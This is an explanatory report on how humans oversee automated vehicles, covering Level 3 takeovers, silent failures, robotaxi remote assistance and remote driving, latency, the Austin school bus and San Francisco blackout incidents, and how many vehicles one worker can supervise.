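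China, by contrast, approved two Level 3 saloons for sale in December 2025, according to UA.News' *Volkswagen receives permit in China to test Level 3 system*. Changan's car may use the system at up to 50 km/h on designated expressways in Chongqing, and BAIC's Arcfox at up to 80 km/h on three routes in Beijing. Global Times' *Volkswagen secures L3 testing permit as China-Germany auto innovation co-op grows* reported in October 2026 that the ministry was still working on a second batch of approvals. Faster systems are at the testing stage. TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026) describes a permit for road tests, not for sales.

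Limiting an automated driving system to low speeds makes crashes easier to avoid, but it also causes takeovers. A system that works only up to 50 km/h has to hand control back to the driver every time a traffic jam clears.

### When no request comes

The UN procedure begins when the system detects a problem. In a silent failure, the system does not detect the problem and continues to drive, so it triggers neither the 10-second wait nor the automatic stop.

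Eriksson and colleagues cite a review in which drivers without automation took about one second to respond to a sudden event. Drivers using Level 1 or Level 2 systems took 1.1 to 1.5 seconds longer to respond to a sudden failure, even though they were supposed to be supervising. A Level 3 driver looking at a screen might not notice a failure until the car hit something.

Most of the research covers the easier case, in which the system asks the driver to take over. Only 34 of the 520 average takeover times that Zhang and colleagues collected came from takeovers without a request. Those times were slightly shorter, at 2.40 seconds against 2.75, probably because many came from Level 2 experiments whose drivers were already watching. When researchers compared the two cases within the same experiment, drivers responded faster with a request.

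A takeover request can come too late to be of much use. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two real cars in situations that made them drift out of their lane. On average, one issued its request 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds. The shortest average takeover time in Zhang and colleagues' collection was longer, at 0.69 seconds, so a driver who waited for the warning had no effective control.

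The simulator study by George and colleagues at Delft University of Technology tested whether the way drivers share the steering with the software affects how they respond to a silent failure. The 24 participants each wore a virtual-reality headset and held a steering wheel that could push back. They had no pedals, and the car drove at a fixed 50 km/h along a two-lane country road, repeatedly pulling out to overtake slower traffic while other vehicles approached. Participants did one run with fully manual steering, then eight with automation. In each automated run, the software followed a path that would hit a motorcyclist unless the driver steered away.

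Half of the automated runs used shared control, in which the driver and the software steer at once, and the other half used traded control, in which they take turns. In traded control, the software stopped steering entirely if the driver's force exceeded a small threshold. It gradually resumed steering once the force had stayed below that threshold for more than a second.

Drivers responded about 1.3 standard deviations earlier with shared control than with traded control, left more time before a possible collision with the motorcyclist, and needed less force at the wheel. However, the researchers timed the response differently in the two modes. In shared control, they counted it from when the driver's force began to oppose the software's, and in traded control from when the driver gained authority over the steering. Some of the difference in reaction time could come from those definitions.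 They do not affect the difference in time to collision, but that difference was smaller, at about a third of a standard deviation.

After each automated run, participants rated statements such as "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle". The researchers had predicted 15 links between these ratings and the way people drove, and confirmed one. The more the driver and the software pushed against each other, the less the driver felt the car had understood their intentions.

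The car's software followed a pre-recorded path and did not adapt to the driver, so the feeling of being understood came from meeting little resistance. A manufacturer could produce the same feeling by tuning the force in the wheel, without making the software any better at inferring what the driver wants.

Drivers' sense of control was no better a guide. Those who reacted later to the failure reported more control. The researchers had expected the opposite, and suggest that late reactions call for bigger corrections, which people may notice more. Participants also felt highly responsible in both modes, after the researchers had told them they would need to intervene. A driver could therefore report feeling in control and responsible in an interview or questionnaire, yet still react too late.

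Participants reported stronger feelings of control, cooperation, safety and trust with shared control, but these results were exploratory and the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The participants were 23 to 36 years old, came from the university and faced no risk of injury in the simulator. The software was deliberately simple and gave no warnings in either mode. George and colleagues present the work mainly as a trial of their method. The study gives some reason to think that drivers who continuously share the steering catch a silent failure sooner, but a carmaker would need a larger test with real pedals before relying on this result.

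### Not knowing who is driving

In all these cases, the driver at least knows whether the automation is on. Mode confusion is a mistaken belief about which mode a system is in, and therefore about which tasks it is doing. The problem first appeared in aviation. In 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed into a mountain near Strasbourg, and investigators thought it likely that the crew had entered a descent angle while the autopilot was set to treat the number as a rate of descent.

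Drivers can face similar confusion when different actions switch off different functions. In the Tesla that Eriksson and colleagues used, pressing the brake or pushing the control stalk forwards turned off both the automatic steering and the cruise control. Turning the wheel turned off only the automatic steering, so if a driver nudged it, the car could hold its speed but no longer follow the road. NHTSA identified 111 crashes in which drivers had accidentally switched off Autopilot's steering.

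Drivers can also make the opposite mistake of believing that they are driving when the software still is, or has resumed control. In the Delft experiment's traded mode, a driver who steered round the motorcyclist and then relaxed their grip for more than a second would start to hand the steering back, whether or not they meant to. Several participants said they had to readjust after control switched abruptly.

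If overriding the automated steering takes little force, the driver can easily correct the car in an emergency, but can also easily switch the steering off by accident with a knee or while reaching for a drink. Requiring more force prevents these accidental overrides but makes it harder for the driver to intervene deliberately. UN Regulation 157 requires a force threshold that prevents unintentional override, and lets the threshold vary with how attentive the driver is.

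In a car that offers both Level 2 and Level 3, the driver may also confuse the two, because they can feel identical from the driver's seat. Only Level 3 lets the driver watch a film instead of the road. The regulation therefore does not let a Level 3 system switch automatically to continuous driver assistance when the driver takes over. The driver has to turn that assistance on separately, which makes it harder to mistake Level 2 for Level 3.

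## How remote workers advise or drive a vehicle

A Level 4 vehicle may have nobody on board who can drive it. When its software cannot handle a situation, the remote worker who helps may be in another state or on another continent. Some of these workers only advise the vehicle while its own system keeps driving, and others can steer it themselves.

Most of the public information about what remote workers do comes from letters that Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox sent to US Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) writes that nobody can steer Aurora's driverless lorries remotely, and that the lorries act on a remote worker's suggestion only if the system can find a safe way to do so. The letters are the companies' own accounts, and all seven companies refused to disclose how often workers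 intervene, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026), which compares their answers.

### From doubt to reply

Suppose a robotaxi turns into a street where a lorry has stopped across most of the lane. A person in a yellow vest stands next to the lorry, waving. The system detects both but cannot determine whether the wave means "come past" or "stay back", so it stops and requests help.

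The request gives the worker a view of the scene, along with a question or a proposed plan. At Zoox, workers can also see what the system has detected and what it intends to do. At Motional, they can see through the exterior cameras and sensors but not into the cabin. Waymo's software sends each request to an available worker who has passed a test for that type of task. The tasks range from checking whether the car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle.

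The worker looks at the scene and replies, which takes seconds at Waymo, then returns to a pool and may help a different car next. This keeps each task short, but the worker has a few seconds to understand a scene that the software could not handle, without the context a driver gets from travelling down the street.

The system still controls the vehicle while it waits for a remote worker to answer. According to Waymo's letter, the company's system resolves the vast majority of requests before the worker answers. A Motional car is usually stationary or moving very slowly when it requests help. If the worker cannot solve the problem, the car stays where it is and the company may send someone to it.

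When a remote worker replies, the system compares the reply with the current surroundings and can follow, delay or reject it. Waymo gives the example of a car that held back from a suggested route because it had detected a cyclist about to enter the route. Once the road was clear, the car reversed to make space, the worker proposed rejoining the road, and the car did so.

Requests for remote help change as the software improves. In 2022, about 90% of Motional's remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles. The company puts the share at about 6% now that its cars are better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles.

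A worker usually gets involved only when the software detects that it is uncertain. Waymo's workers do not watch its cars for signs of trouble, and Tesla's work from a queue of requests and cannot connect to a car at will. If the software makes a mistake without detecting any uncertainty, it sends no request, just as a Level 3 car issues no takeover request in a silent failure. A passenger may still notice the mistake, and riders in a Tesla robotaxi can request help and talk to a worker over an audio link.

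### Who has final authority

The companies use words such as "guidance" and "assistance" for tasks that give the worker very different amounts of power.

| Task | What the worker sends | Who holds final authority |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a question | A fact, sometimes just yes or no | The system, although it may have no way to check the answer |
| Proposing a path | Approval of the system's plan, or a different path | The system, which checks whether the path is safe before following it |
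| Driving | Steering, braking and acceleration | The worker, within limits that the system enforces |

A Motional worker might propose two lane changes in a row to get past a blocked pick-up area. At May Mobility, a worker can approve a manoeuvre outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour, but the system can still reject or delay it.

The car follows a proposed path only if the worker considers it sensible and the system finds it clear. If each missed one obstacle in 100, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss one obstacle in 10,000. Their mistakes are probably related, since both rely on the same cameras, but two checks are still better than one. The system's check is weaker when the worker drives remotely, or answers a question about something the system cannot establish for itself.

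Phil Koopman, who researches the safety of automated vehicles, doubts that the line between advising and driving is as clear as Waymo suggests. Waymo told a Senate hearing that its vehicle is always in charge of the driving task. Koopman replies in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that a vehicle can be in charge of the task without performing all of it. A worker who tells a car that it can go past an obstacle has contributed to a tactical decision, even if the software steers.

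By Baum and Laux's test, the worker is a gate if the car cannot go on without a reply. The worker is therefore a gate when a stationary Motional car needs approval for its plan, but not when a Waymo car resolves the question itself before the worker answers. Whether the same worker decides the outcome can vary from one request to the next.

### How far a vehicle travels during the delay

The table lists the latency figures from Markey's report and adds the distance a vehicle travels in that time at a city speed and a motorway speed. The typical figures are one-way latencies.

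| Company | Latency | Distance at 14 m/s (50 km/h) | Distance at 30 m/s (108 km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motional, worker to vehicle | 80 ms | 1.1 m | 2.4 m |
| May Mobility, typical | 100–140 ms | 1.4–2.0 m | 3.0–4.2 m |
| Waymo, US workers | 150 ms | 2.1 m | 4.5 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | 2.8 m | 6.0 m |
| Waymo, overseas workers | 250 ms | 3.5 m | 7.5 m |
| Motional, vehicle to worker | 300 ms | 4.2 m | 9.0 m |
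| Zoox, worst case | 333 ms | 4.7 m | 10.0 m |
| May Mobility, worst case | 500 ms | 7.0 m | 15.0 m |

Waymo's figures are medians, so half of its messages take longer, and its letter gives no worst case. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. Tesla's omission is more serious, because Tesla is the only one of the seven companies that lets its remote workers drive.

At Motional, information from the vehicle takes almost four times as long to reach the remote worker as the worker's reply takes to return, probably because video contains far more data than a short instruction. The two delays total 380 milliseconds, during which a vehicle at city speed travels about 5 metres.

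In remote assistance, the worker's thinking time usually adds much more delay than the connection. If a worker in the Philippines took five seconds to answer a Waymo car, the exchange would last 5.5 seconds, and a car moving at 14 m/s would travel 77 metres in that time. If a worker in the United States took the same five seconds, the exchange would be 0.2 seconds shorter and the car would travel about 3 metres less.

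Remote assistance is too slow to prevent most collisions, and Waymo says its requests for assistance are not meant for that. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes a crash in Santa Monica, California, in which a school pupil crossed quickly between queuing cars. A Waymo travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) braked but still hit her, causing minor injuries. A remote worker called the emergency services after the collision and later directed the car to the kerb.

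A car that stops before it asks for help doesn't travel any distance while it waits, but the scene around it can still change. The worker cannot react to anything that happens after they send the reply, so the car's driving system has to. Zoox says its robotaxis would not act on advice based on an outdated picture if that advice conflicted with the actual conditions.

Senator Markey's office found no research or federal standard that identifies the latency at which remote assistance becomes dangerous, so each company sets its own limit. Several companies told Markey that a vehicle pulls over or stops if the connection becomes too slow or fails.

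### Where the workers are and what licences they hold

Waymo is the only one of the seven companies with remote workers abroad. About half of its remote workers are in two cities in the Philippines, and the rest are in Arizona and Michigan. The workers in the Philippines must hold a Philippine driving licence but do not need a US one. At the other six companies, all the remote workers hold a US licence, except for a few at Motional whose physical disabilities prevent them from getting one.

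Markey's office objects to the use of overseas workers on the grounds that road rules differ between countries and that a US licence shows minimum competence. Waymo says it trains its overseas workers in local road rules, tests their English and requires clean driving records. It reserves the most complex tasks, such as responding to a collision, for a team in the United States.

A driving licence of either kind is weak evidence that someone can do this job, because examiners do not check whether a driver can judge an unfamiliar scene from video in a few seconds. Waymo also trains workers on recordings of real events and tests them on each type of request, which is much closer to the work, but it has not published how often they answer correctly.

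In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's programme and spent several days at one of its sites. According to Waymo, the auditors looked at training and daily practice, and checked that the work counted as remote assistance, not remote driving. The audit was closer to the checklist that Langer and colleagues describe than to an experiment that measures workers' mistakes.

Waymo and Markey's office also disagree about how much distance affects latency. Waymo argues that the network matters far more than distance, because its two American centres are over 1,000 miles apart and have the same latency. Markey's office points to the extra 100 milliseconds for workers overseas. Distance must explain part of that difference, because signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond and so take at least 55 milliseconds to cross the roughly 11,000 kilometres between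 California and Manila.

Working conditions also vary between companies. Aurora's workers do 12-hour shifts with breaks, while May Mobility's work less than eight hours and get a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Waymo assesses its workers on correctness and handling time, and Motional also measures how long its workers take to resolve a request. Assessing workers on speed gives them a reason to answer before they are sure, although Waymo withdraws a worker's certification immediately after a mistake.

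### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a bus showing these signals and to remain stopped. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary NTSB report, describes how a vehicle with an automated driving system passed the bus.

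An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming school bus. Three other vehicles then passed the bus. The Waymo sent a question to a remote worker in Novi, Michigan: "Is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed before the worker answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind the Waymo did the same. There was no crash.

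The software had correctly stopped the vehicle, but a human's answer overrode the stop. This mistake counts against the arrangement by Gaube and colleagues' standard of reducing harm.

The Austin case also raises doubts about all seven companies' promise to Markey that their systems would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo's letter makes the narrower claim that the company designed its system to refuse unsafe paths and checks this with every software release. The promise may well hold for unsafe paths but not for wrong answers to the system's questions. A system can reject a path that leads into a cyclist because it can detect the cyclist. In Austin, the lane ahead may have been clear, and the system was unsure only about whether the signals were on. To reject the worker's answer, it would have needed good evidence of its own that they were.

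The system therefore kept final authority over the driving, but in practice the worker decided whether the car stayed or went. The worker also had time to look, since the car was stopped. Of the five questions in the test for effective control, the worker seems to have failed mainly the one about understanding.

The NTSB has not explained why the worker answered "No". A frozen or blurred picture could have hidden the bus's signals, or the worker may have rushed or assumed from the passing traffic that the bus was not loading. Markey's office asked whether the worker held a US licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture, but neither the lack of a licence nor a slow connection is a likely cause. The worker was in Michigan, so they probably held a US licence, and a typical delay of 150 milliseconds would not hide signals that were already on when the car stopped.

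The form of the question may also have contributed to the error. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off, and the system could not distinguish between the two. The wrong "no" put children at risk, whereas a wrong "yes" would have kept an empty car waiting for about a minute. Waymo could require a second worker to confirm a "no", although two people looking at the same poor picture might make the same mistake.

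In a large fleet, even very careful workers will sometimes give a car the wrong answer. Waymo's chief safety officer said the company's cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. If 1,000 of those weekly encounters led to a question and workers answered 99.9% of them correctly, one answer a week would still be wrong on average.

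Remote workers may not account for most of Waymo's school bus violations. The company's cars had received at least two dozen in Austin by January 2026, and the NTSB's preliminary report describes a remote worker's answer in only one incident. That incident came a month after Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles over the issue, and in November NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

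Outsiders cannot check the companies' promise against a record of past mistakes. Markey asked each company for details of any crash or near-miss in which remote assistance played a part. Motional reported none, while Waymo and May Mobility treated the information as confidential. The NTSB has not published its final report on the Austin incidents. It said in January 2026 that the investigation could take 12 to 14 months, so the report is likely to appear in early 2027.

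### Driving over a network

In remote driving, cameras on the vehicle film the road, software compresses the video and sends it over a mobile network, and the worker watches it on a screen. The worker's steering and braking commands travel back over the same network.

With a delay of 150 milliseconds each way, a car travelling at 14 m/s is 2.1 metres ahead of where the remote driver sees it, and it travels another 2.1 metres before a command arrives. The delays add about 4 metres to the 14 metres it covers while the driver takes one second to respond.

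Delay also makes steering harder. Drivers steer by making a small correction, seeing the result and adjusting. If the result appears late, the worker may think the first correction did nothing, turn the wheel further, and then have to undo both corrections. It helps to drive slowly, or to move a short distance and wait for the video to update.

Markey's report cites a 2019 study by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues as evidence that a latency of only 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The danger must also depend on speed, because in that time a car travels 9 metres at 67 mph (108 km/h) but 27 centimetres at 2 mph (3 km/h).

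Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) points out that remote drivers also have limited awareness of their surroundings and no physical feel for the vehicle. The cameras may not show a low object close to the bumper, and the width of a gap is hard to judge on a flat screen. Remote drivers must also rely on sight to detect a kerb or slope that a driver in the car could feel through the seat and steering wheel.

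### Tesla's remote drivers

Tesla's letter describes remote driving as a last resort for rare cases. A worker can first try changing the destination, restarting the system or moving the car a short way forwards or backwards. They can take direct control only if the car is moving at no more than 2 mph and the system grants access. They can then drive at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). Tesla says this lets the company move a badly placed car promptly, without waiting for a first responder or its own staff to reach the car.

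Five of the crashes that Tesla has reported to NHTSA happened while a remote worker was driving. *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows* (Lambert, 2026) describes the two from August. Tesla has not published its latency, so the last column of the table assumes 300 milliseconds.

| Date and place | What the car hit | Speed | Distance covered in 300 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
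| July 2025, Austin | Metal fence | 8 mph | 1.1 m |
| January 2026, Austin | Construction barricade | 9 mph | 1.2 m |
| May 2026, Houston | Tree stump | 2 mph | 27 cm |
| August 2026, Dallas | Parked SUV | 0.4 mph | 5 cm |
| August 2026, Austin | Dumpster | 1 mph | 13 cm |

Delay probably doesn't explain the slowest of these crashes. In Dallas, the car was wedged between a concrete mixer and the parked SUV, and the worker more likely misjudged the gap than braked a fraction of a second too late. In Houston, the worker was trying to get the car out of a dead-end road when it went onto a grassy slope and hit a stump that Tesla described as hidden. Someone in the driver's seat might also have missed the stump, but would have felt the car leave the road.

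In July 2025, the worker accelerated, turned left and drove up a kerb before hitting the fence. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxi* reports that a safety monitor was in the car during this crash and the one in January. Each monitor had asked for help. In both crashes, the remote driver therefore had a worse view of the obstacle than the monitor in the car.

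Tesla's speed limit kept the impacts slow but did not prevent them. Tesla's letter also describes limits on acceleration and checks on the connection and the vehicle's condition, but remote workers could still drive into a fence and a parked car. If the workers had only proposed those paths, the system could have rejected them.

Companies file crash reports only after a crash, so every remote intervention in Tesla's reports ended in a collision, a point Electrek emphasises. Tesla does not publish the total number of interventions, so nobody outside the company can calculate how often they go wrong. Five crashes would be an alarming record in 50 sessions, but a good one in 50,000 if they happened at low speed.

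The public learned about the first two crashes involving a remote driver only in May 2026, when Tesla stopped redacting its crash descriptions. Tesla had not recorded the remote driver in the report field meant for that, though it did so for the three later crashes. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from an analyst's newsletter, still counted five such crashes in November, among Tesla's 43 robotaxi crash reports.

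The newsletter found no mention of a remote worker driving in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox. This supports the two companies' claim that their workers do not drive, but it is weak evidence that giving advice is safer than driving. Crash data can easily omit mistakes like the wrong answer about the school bus, which caused no crash.

### Waymo's 2 mph exception

Waymo says it has never used remote driving. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) describes the company's remote workers as giving advice that the system can use or reject. About 70 of them are on duty at a time for 3,000 vehicles, so they could drive only a small part of the fleet at once.

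In its letter to Senator Markey, Waymo describes a tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained worker in the United States can prompt it to move forward a short distance at 2 mph, with its wheels at a fixed angle, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

This avoids much of what makes remote driving difficult. The worker does not have to steer continuously, and at 2 mph the car moves only 27 centimetres in 300 milliseconds. It also has about a twentieth of the energy it would have at 9 mph, the speed at which Tesla's worker hit the barricade. But the Houston crash happened at 2 mph, so driving slowly does not ensure that the worker will see what is in the way.

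Waymo's tool would not help a car stuck in a dead-end road or between two parked vehicles. If the system rejects every suggestion and nobody can drive the car remotely, the car has to wait for someone to arrive, and a car standing in a traffic lane can endanger its passengers and other drivers. Tesla's approach can shorten the wait but adds the risk that the remote driver hits something. To compare the two policies, researchers would need to know how often cars get stuck, how long they wait and how many remote driving sessions end in a crash.

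## How many vehicles one person can oversee

A remote driver can steer only one vehicle at a time, but a worker who answers short questions can serve many. The number depends on how often questions come in, how long each takes to answer and whether they all come in at once.

### The fan-out formula

Roboticists call the number of machines one person can handle the fan-out. The usual formula comes from work in the early 2000s by Dan Olsen, Michael Goodrich and colleagues:

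fan-out = (time a machine runs unaided + time it needs help) ÷ time it needs help

If a robot runs for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help, one person can look after ten such robots by helping each in turn.

The formula assumes that each robot needs help just as the worker finishes with the previous one. It also assumes that the worker never rests and understands each new situation immediately. In practice, two robots will sometimes need help in the same minute, and one has to wait. The formula leaves out this waiting time, which matters more for a car in a traffic lane than for a robot in a warehouse.

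In 2008 Missy Cummings and Paul Mitchell added waiting time to the fan-out formula, which predicts how many vehicles one person can supervise, and applied it to people supervising simulated drones. They counted the time a drone waits while the operator works out its situation, deals with another drone, or has not noticed that it needs attention. The predicted fan-out fell by up to 67%, mostly because operators failed to notice drones that needed attention. Even when the drones were highly automated and operators only handled exceptions, it fell by 36%.

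### Why queues form

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a better estimate. The table applies its standard formulas to requests that arrive at random and take an average of 30 seconds to handle, though some take much longer than others.

| Share of time workers are busy | Average wait with one worker | Average wait with a shared pool of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 s | Almost none |
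| 80% | 2 min | Less than 1 s |
| 90% | 4.5 min | About 1 s |
| 95% | 9.5 min | About 5 s |
| 99% | 50 min | About 40 s |

A single worker who is busy 90% of the time has six free minutes an hour, but cannot save them for when three cars need help at once. In a pool of workers, someone is usually free even when several colleagues are handling long requests. This is a good reason to pool workers, as Waymo does, rather than assign each one a fixed set of cars.

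A shared pool of operators works well only while the requests for help are unrelated. If one event causes many cars to need help at once, requests can arrive faster than the whole team can answer them, and the queue grows until fewer requests come in.

### Waymo's 43 vehicles per worker

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty for some 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per worker. Assuming each request takes 30 seconds, one worker can answer 120 requests an hour and the team can answer 8,400, or 2.8 requests an hour per vehicle.

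Waymo's cars were driving more than 4 million miles and making more than 400,000 trips a week, or an average of about 24,000 miles and 2,400 trips an hour. The team could therefore keep up with one request every 2.8 miles, or 3.5 per trip, if demand were the same at every hour. Demand varies, however, and Waymo told Senator Markey in a letter that it tracks requests by city and time of day to plan staffing.

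The figure of 43 is the number of cars in the fleet per worker, so it does not measure workload. Some of the 3,000 cars are parked or charging at any moment, and some of the 70 workers are on the team that handles collisions. Measuring workload would require the number of requests, which Waymo has not disclosed.

If all 3,000 cars asked for help at once, each worker would have 43 requests to answer. Clearing the queue would take about 21 minutes, and the average car would wait about 11. This is unlikely to happen across a national fleet, but it can happen to all the cars in one city.

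### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but it sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission that in these cases the cars do not cross until the worker answers.

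Waymo detected the first dark traffic signals around noon, and its cars handled them for several hours. At about 5 p.m. requests from the cars rose well above normal and answers began to take longer, so some cars waited at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. It had kept the service running partly to let riders finish their trips, and the power company's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

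Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that the commission's rules class as needing outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved cars 62 times. Waymo says some of the stops were unrelated to dark traffic signals, such as when a car was stuck behind other traffic.

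The simple calculation does not fully explain these delays. If all 829 cars had sent a request at once and each request had taken 30 seconds, a team of 70 would have cleared the queue in about six minutes. Requests from dark junctions may have taken longer than 30 seconds, and the same workers were also serving other cities. A car could also join the queue again if it met another dark signal a few streets later. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but not how many of those crossings involved a request.

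The waiting also affected other people in the city. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 reported incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late, and another car blocked a fire crew on its way to a fire. The agency thinks its transit figures are far too low because its staff had more urgent things to do than file reports.

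Emergency dispatchers also faced a queue when they called Waymo's hotline for first responders. They made 31 calls totalling two hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Firefighters rely on the hotline to get cars moved, and it failed when the city most needed it. It had also failed on a smaller scale one afternoon in June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without getting an effective response.

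Waymo has since added an internal alert that warns staff when requests about dark traffic signals suddenly rise, and staff can now mark a whole region as having a blackout. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, said that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). One decision about the region replaces thousands of decisions about single junctions. Baum and Laux call this kind of limit set in advance anticipatory oversight. But nobody then checks a car's decision at a particular junction before it crosses.

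Waymo introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was small. An extra check takes a few seconds when there are only a handful of cars, but it can block a street when there are hundreds in a blackout. The company says it can bring in more remote workers when demand rises, but at a city hearing in March 2026 its representatives could not say how many extra staff it had hired for such surges.

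Events other than power cuts can strand many cars at once. On 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks show and blocked it for hours, according to KQED (2026).

### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, Apollo Go robotaxis, run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m. and suspected a system failure, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* cites a traffic officer who put the number of cars at 100 or more. Nobody was hurt. The doors opened, but some passengers did not want to step out into heavy traffic. Local media reported that some spent nearly two hours in the cars.

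Passengers had trouble reaching anyone. One said the system hung up each time he pressed the emergency button, and that he called customer service more than 20 times before someone answered. His account appears in 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), a Chinese news report on the service's return to parts of Wuhan after about four months.

Baidu had still not commented on the cause later in April, when The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* reported that regulators had stopped issuing new permits. According to Financial News (2026), an officer at the scene said the signals to around 100 cars had cut out at the same time. A July commentary, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), likewise says that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform and stopped where they were, as they were programmed to. Neither account is an official finding.

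If they are right, the staffing ratio hardly mattered in Wuhan, because the cars had lost their connection and even one worker per car could not have advised them. More people answering phones could have told passengers what was happening and sent help sooner. In San Francisco, the cars could still receive answers, so twice as many workers might have halved the wait.

### What supervisors can keep up with

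Both events overwhelmed a system, but individual workers also have limits on an ordinary day. In a 2007 experiment by Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain, 42 US Navy personnel redirected simulated missiles in flight while doing other tasks. Those supervising 16 missiles did significantly worse on three performance measures than those supervising 8 or 12, and they understood the situation less well. Cummings and Guerlain suggested that performance drops once an operator is busy more than about 70% of the time.

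By that rule, Waymo's team should plan for about 5,900 requests an hour, or two per vehicle, instead of 8,400. The queueing table would allow a much heavier load because it measures only how long the cars wait, and a pool of 70 workers keeps waits very short even when they are busy 90% of the time. It doesn't account for the mistakes tired workers can make even when they answer promptly.

Too little work is also a problem, because people get distracted. In a four-hour simulation that Cummings and colleagues reported in 2013, people supervised several unmanned vehicles that needed their input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. They were distracted almost half of the time. Four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the session, but they seem to have switched their attention back often enough to notice what mattered.

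Findings about missile and drone operators only partly apply to robotaxis. Navy operators followed the same missiles throughout, so they had a lot to keep track of but knew each one's history. A Waymo worker handles one request at a time, but each involves a new car and a new street. Without accuracy figures from Waymo, outsiders cannot tell whether its workers make more mistakes during busy hours.

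Cummings, now at George Mason University, thinks the power cut shows the need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

### Delivery robots

Woowa Brothers runs pavement delivery robots in Seoul for its food delivery service, Baemin. One worker can now supervise more than 20 of them, up from two or three. After two years of commercial service, remote workers stepped in about one-eighth as often per delivery as at the start. These figures come from *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* (Rojas, 2026), which credits them to The Korea Times.

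These figures fit the fan-out formula well. If each intervention takes as long as before, an eighth as many interventions should allow eight times as many robots, or 16 to 24.

The robots also cover 99.2% of their distance without help. If that meant they needed help only 0.8% of the time, the formula would allow 125 robots per worker. The real number is much lower, probably because a stuck robot takes up the worker's time without covering any distance, and because workers need spare time in case several robots get stuck at once. The percentage of distance covered without help is therefore a poor guide to staffing, even when it is high.

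A robotaxi company cannot simply copy the ratio. A stalled delivery robot is a nuisance on the pavement, and Rojas describes online videos of passers-by pushing stuck robots free. Passers-by cannot push a two-tonne car out of a traffic lane, and the car may have passengers inside.

### Whether the ratios will keep rising

The companies have good reason to expect each worker to cover more vehicles. Waymo wrote in its letter that better software has materially reduced requests per mile, and that it expects this to continue. Serve Robotics, which runs more than 2,000 delivery robots in the United States, says new software has cut interventions by a third, according to Rojas. By the formula, that alone would let each worker supervise about 50% more robots.

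However, software tends to learn the easy cases first. Suppose a car needs help every 20 minutes. Four in five requests are simple questions that take 7.5 seconds each, and the fifth is a confusing scene that takes two minutes, so the average is 30 seconds and the fan-out is 41. If new software handles all the simple questions, the car needs help only about once every 100 minutes. The fan-out rises only to 51, because the simple questions took up just a fifth of the worker's time. It would have risen to 201 if requests still took 30 seconds on average.

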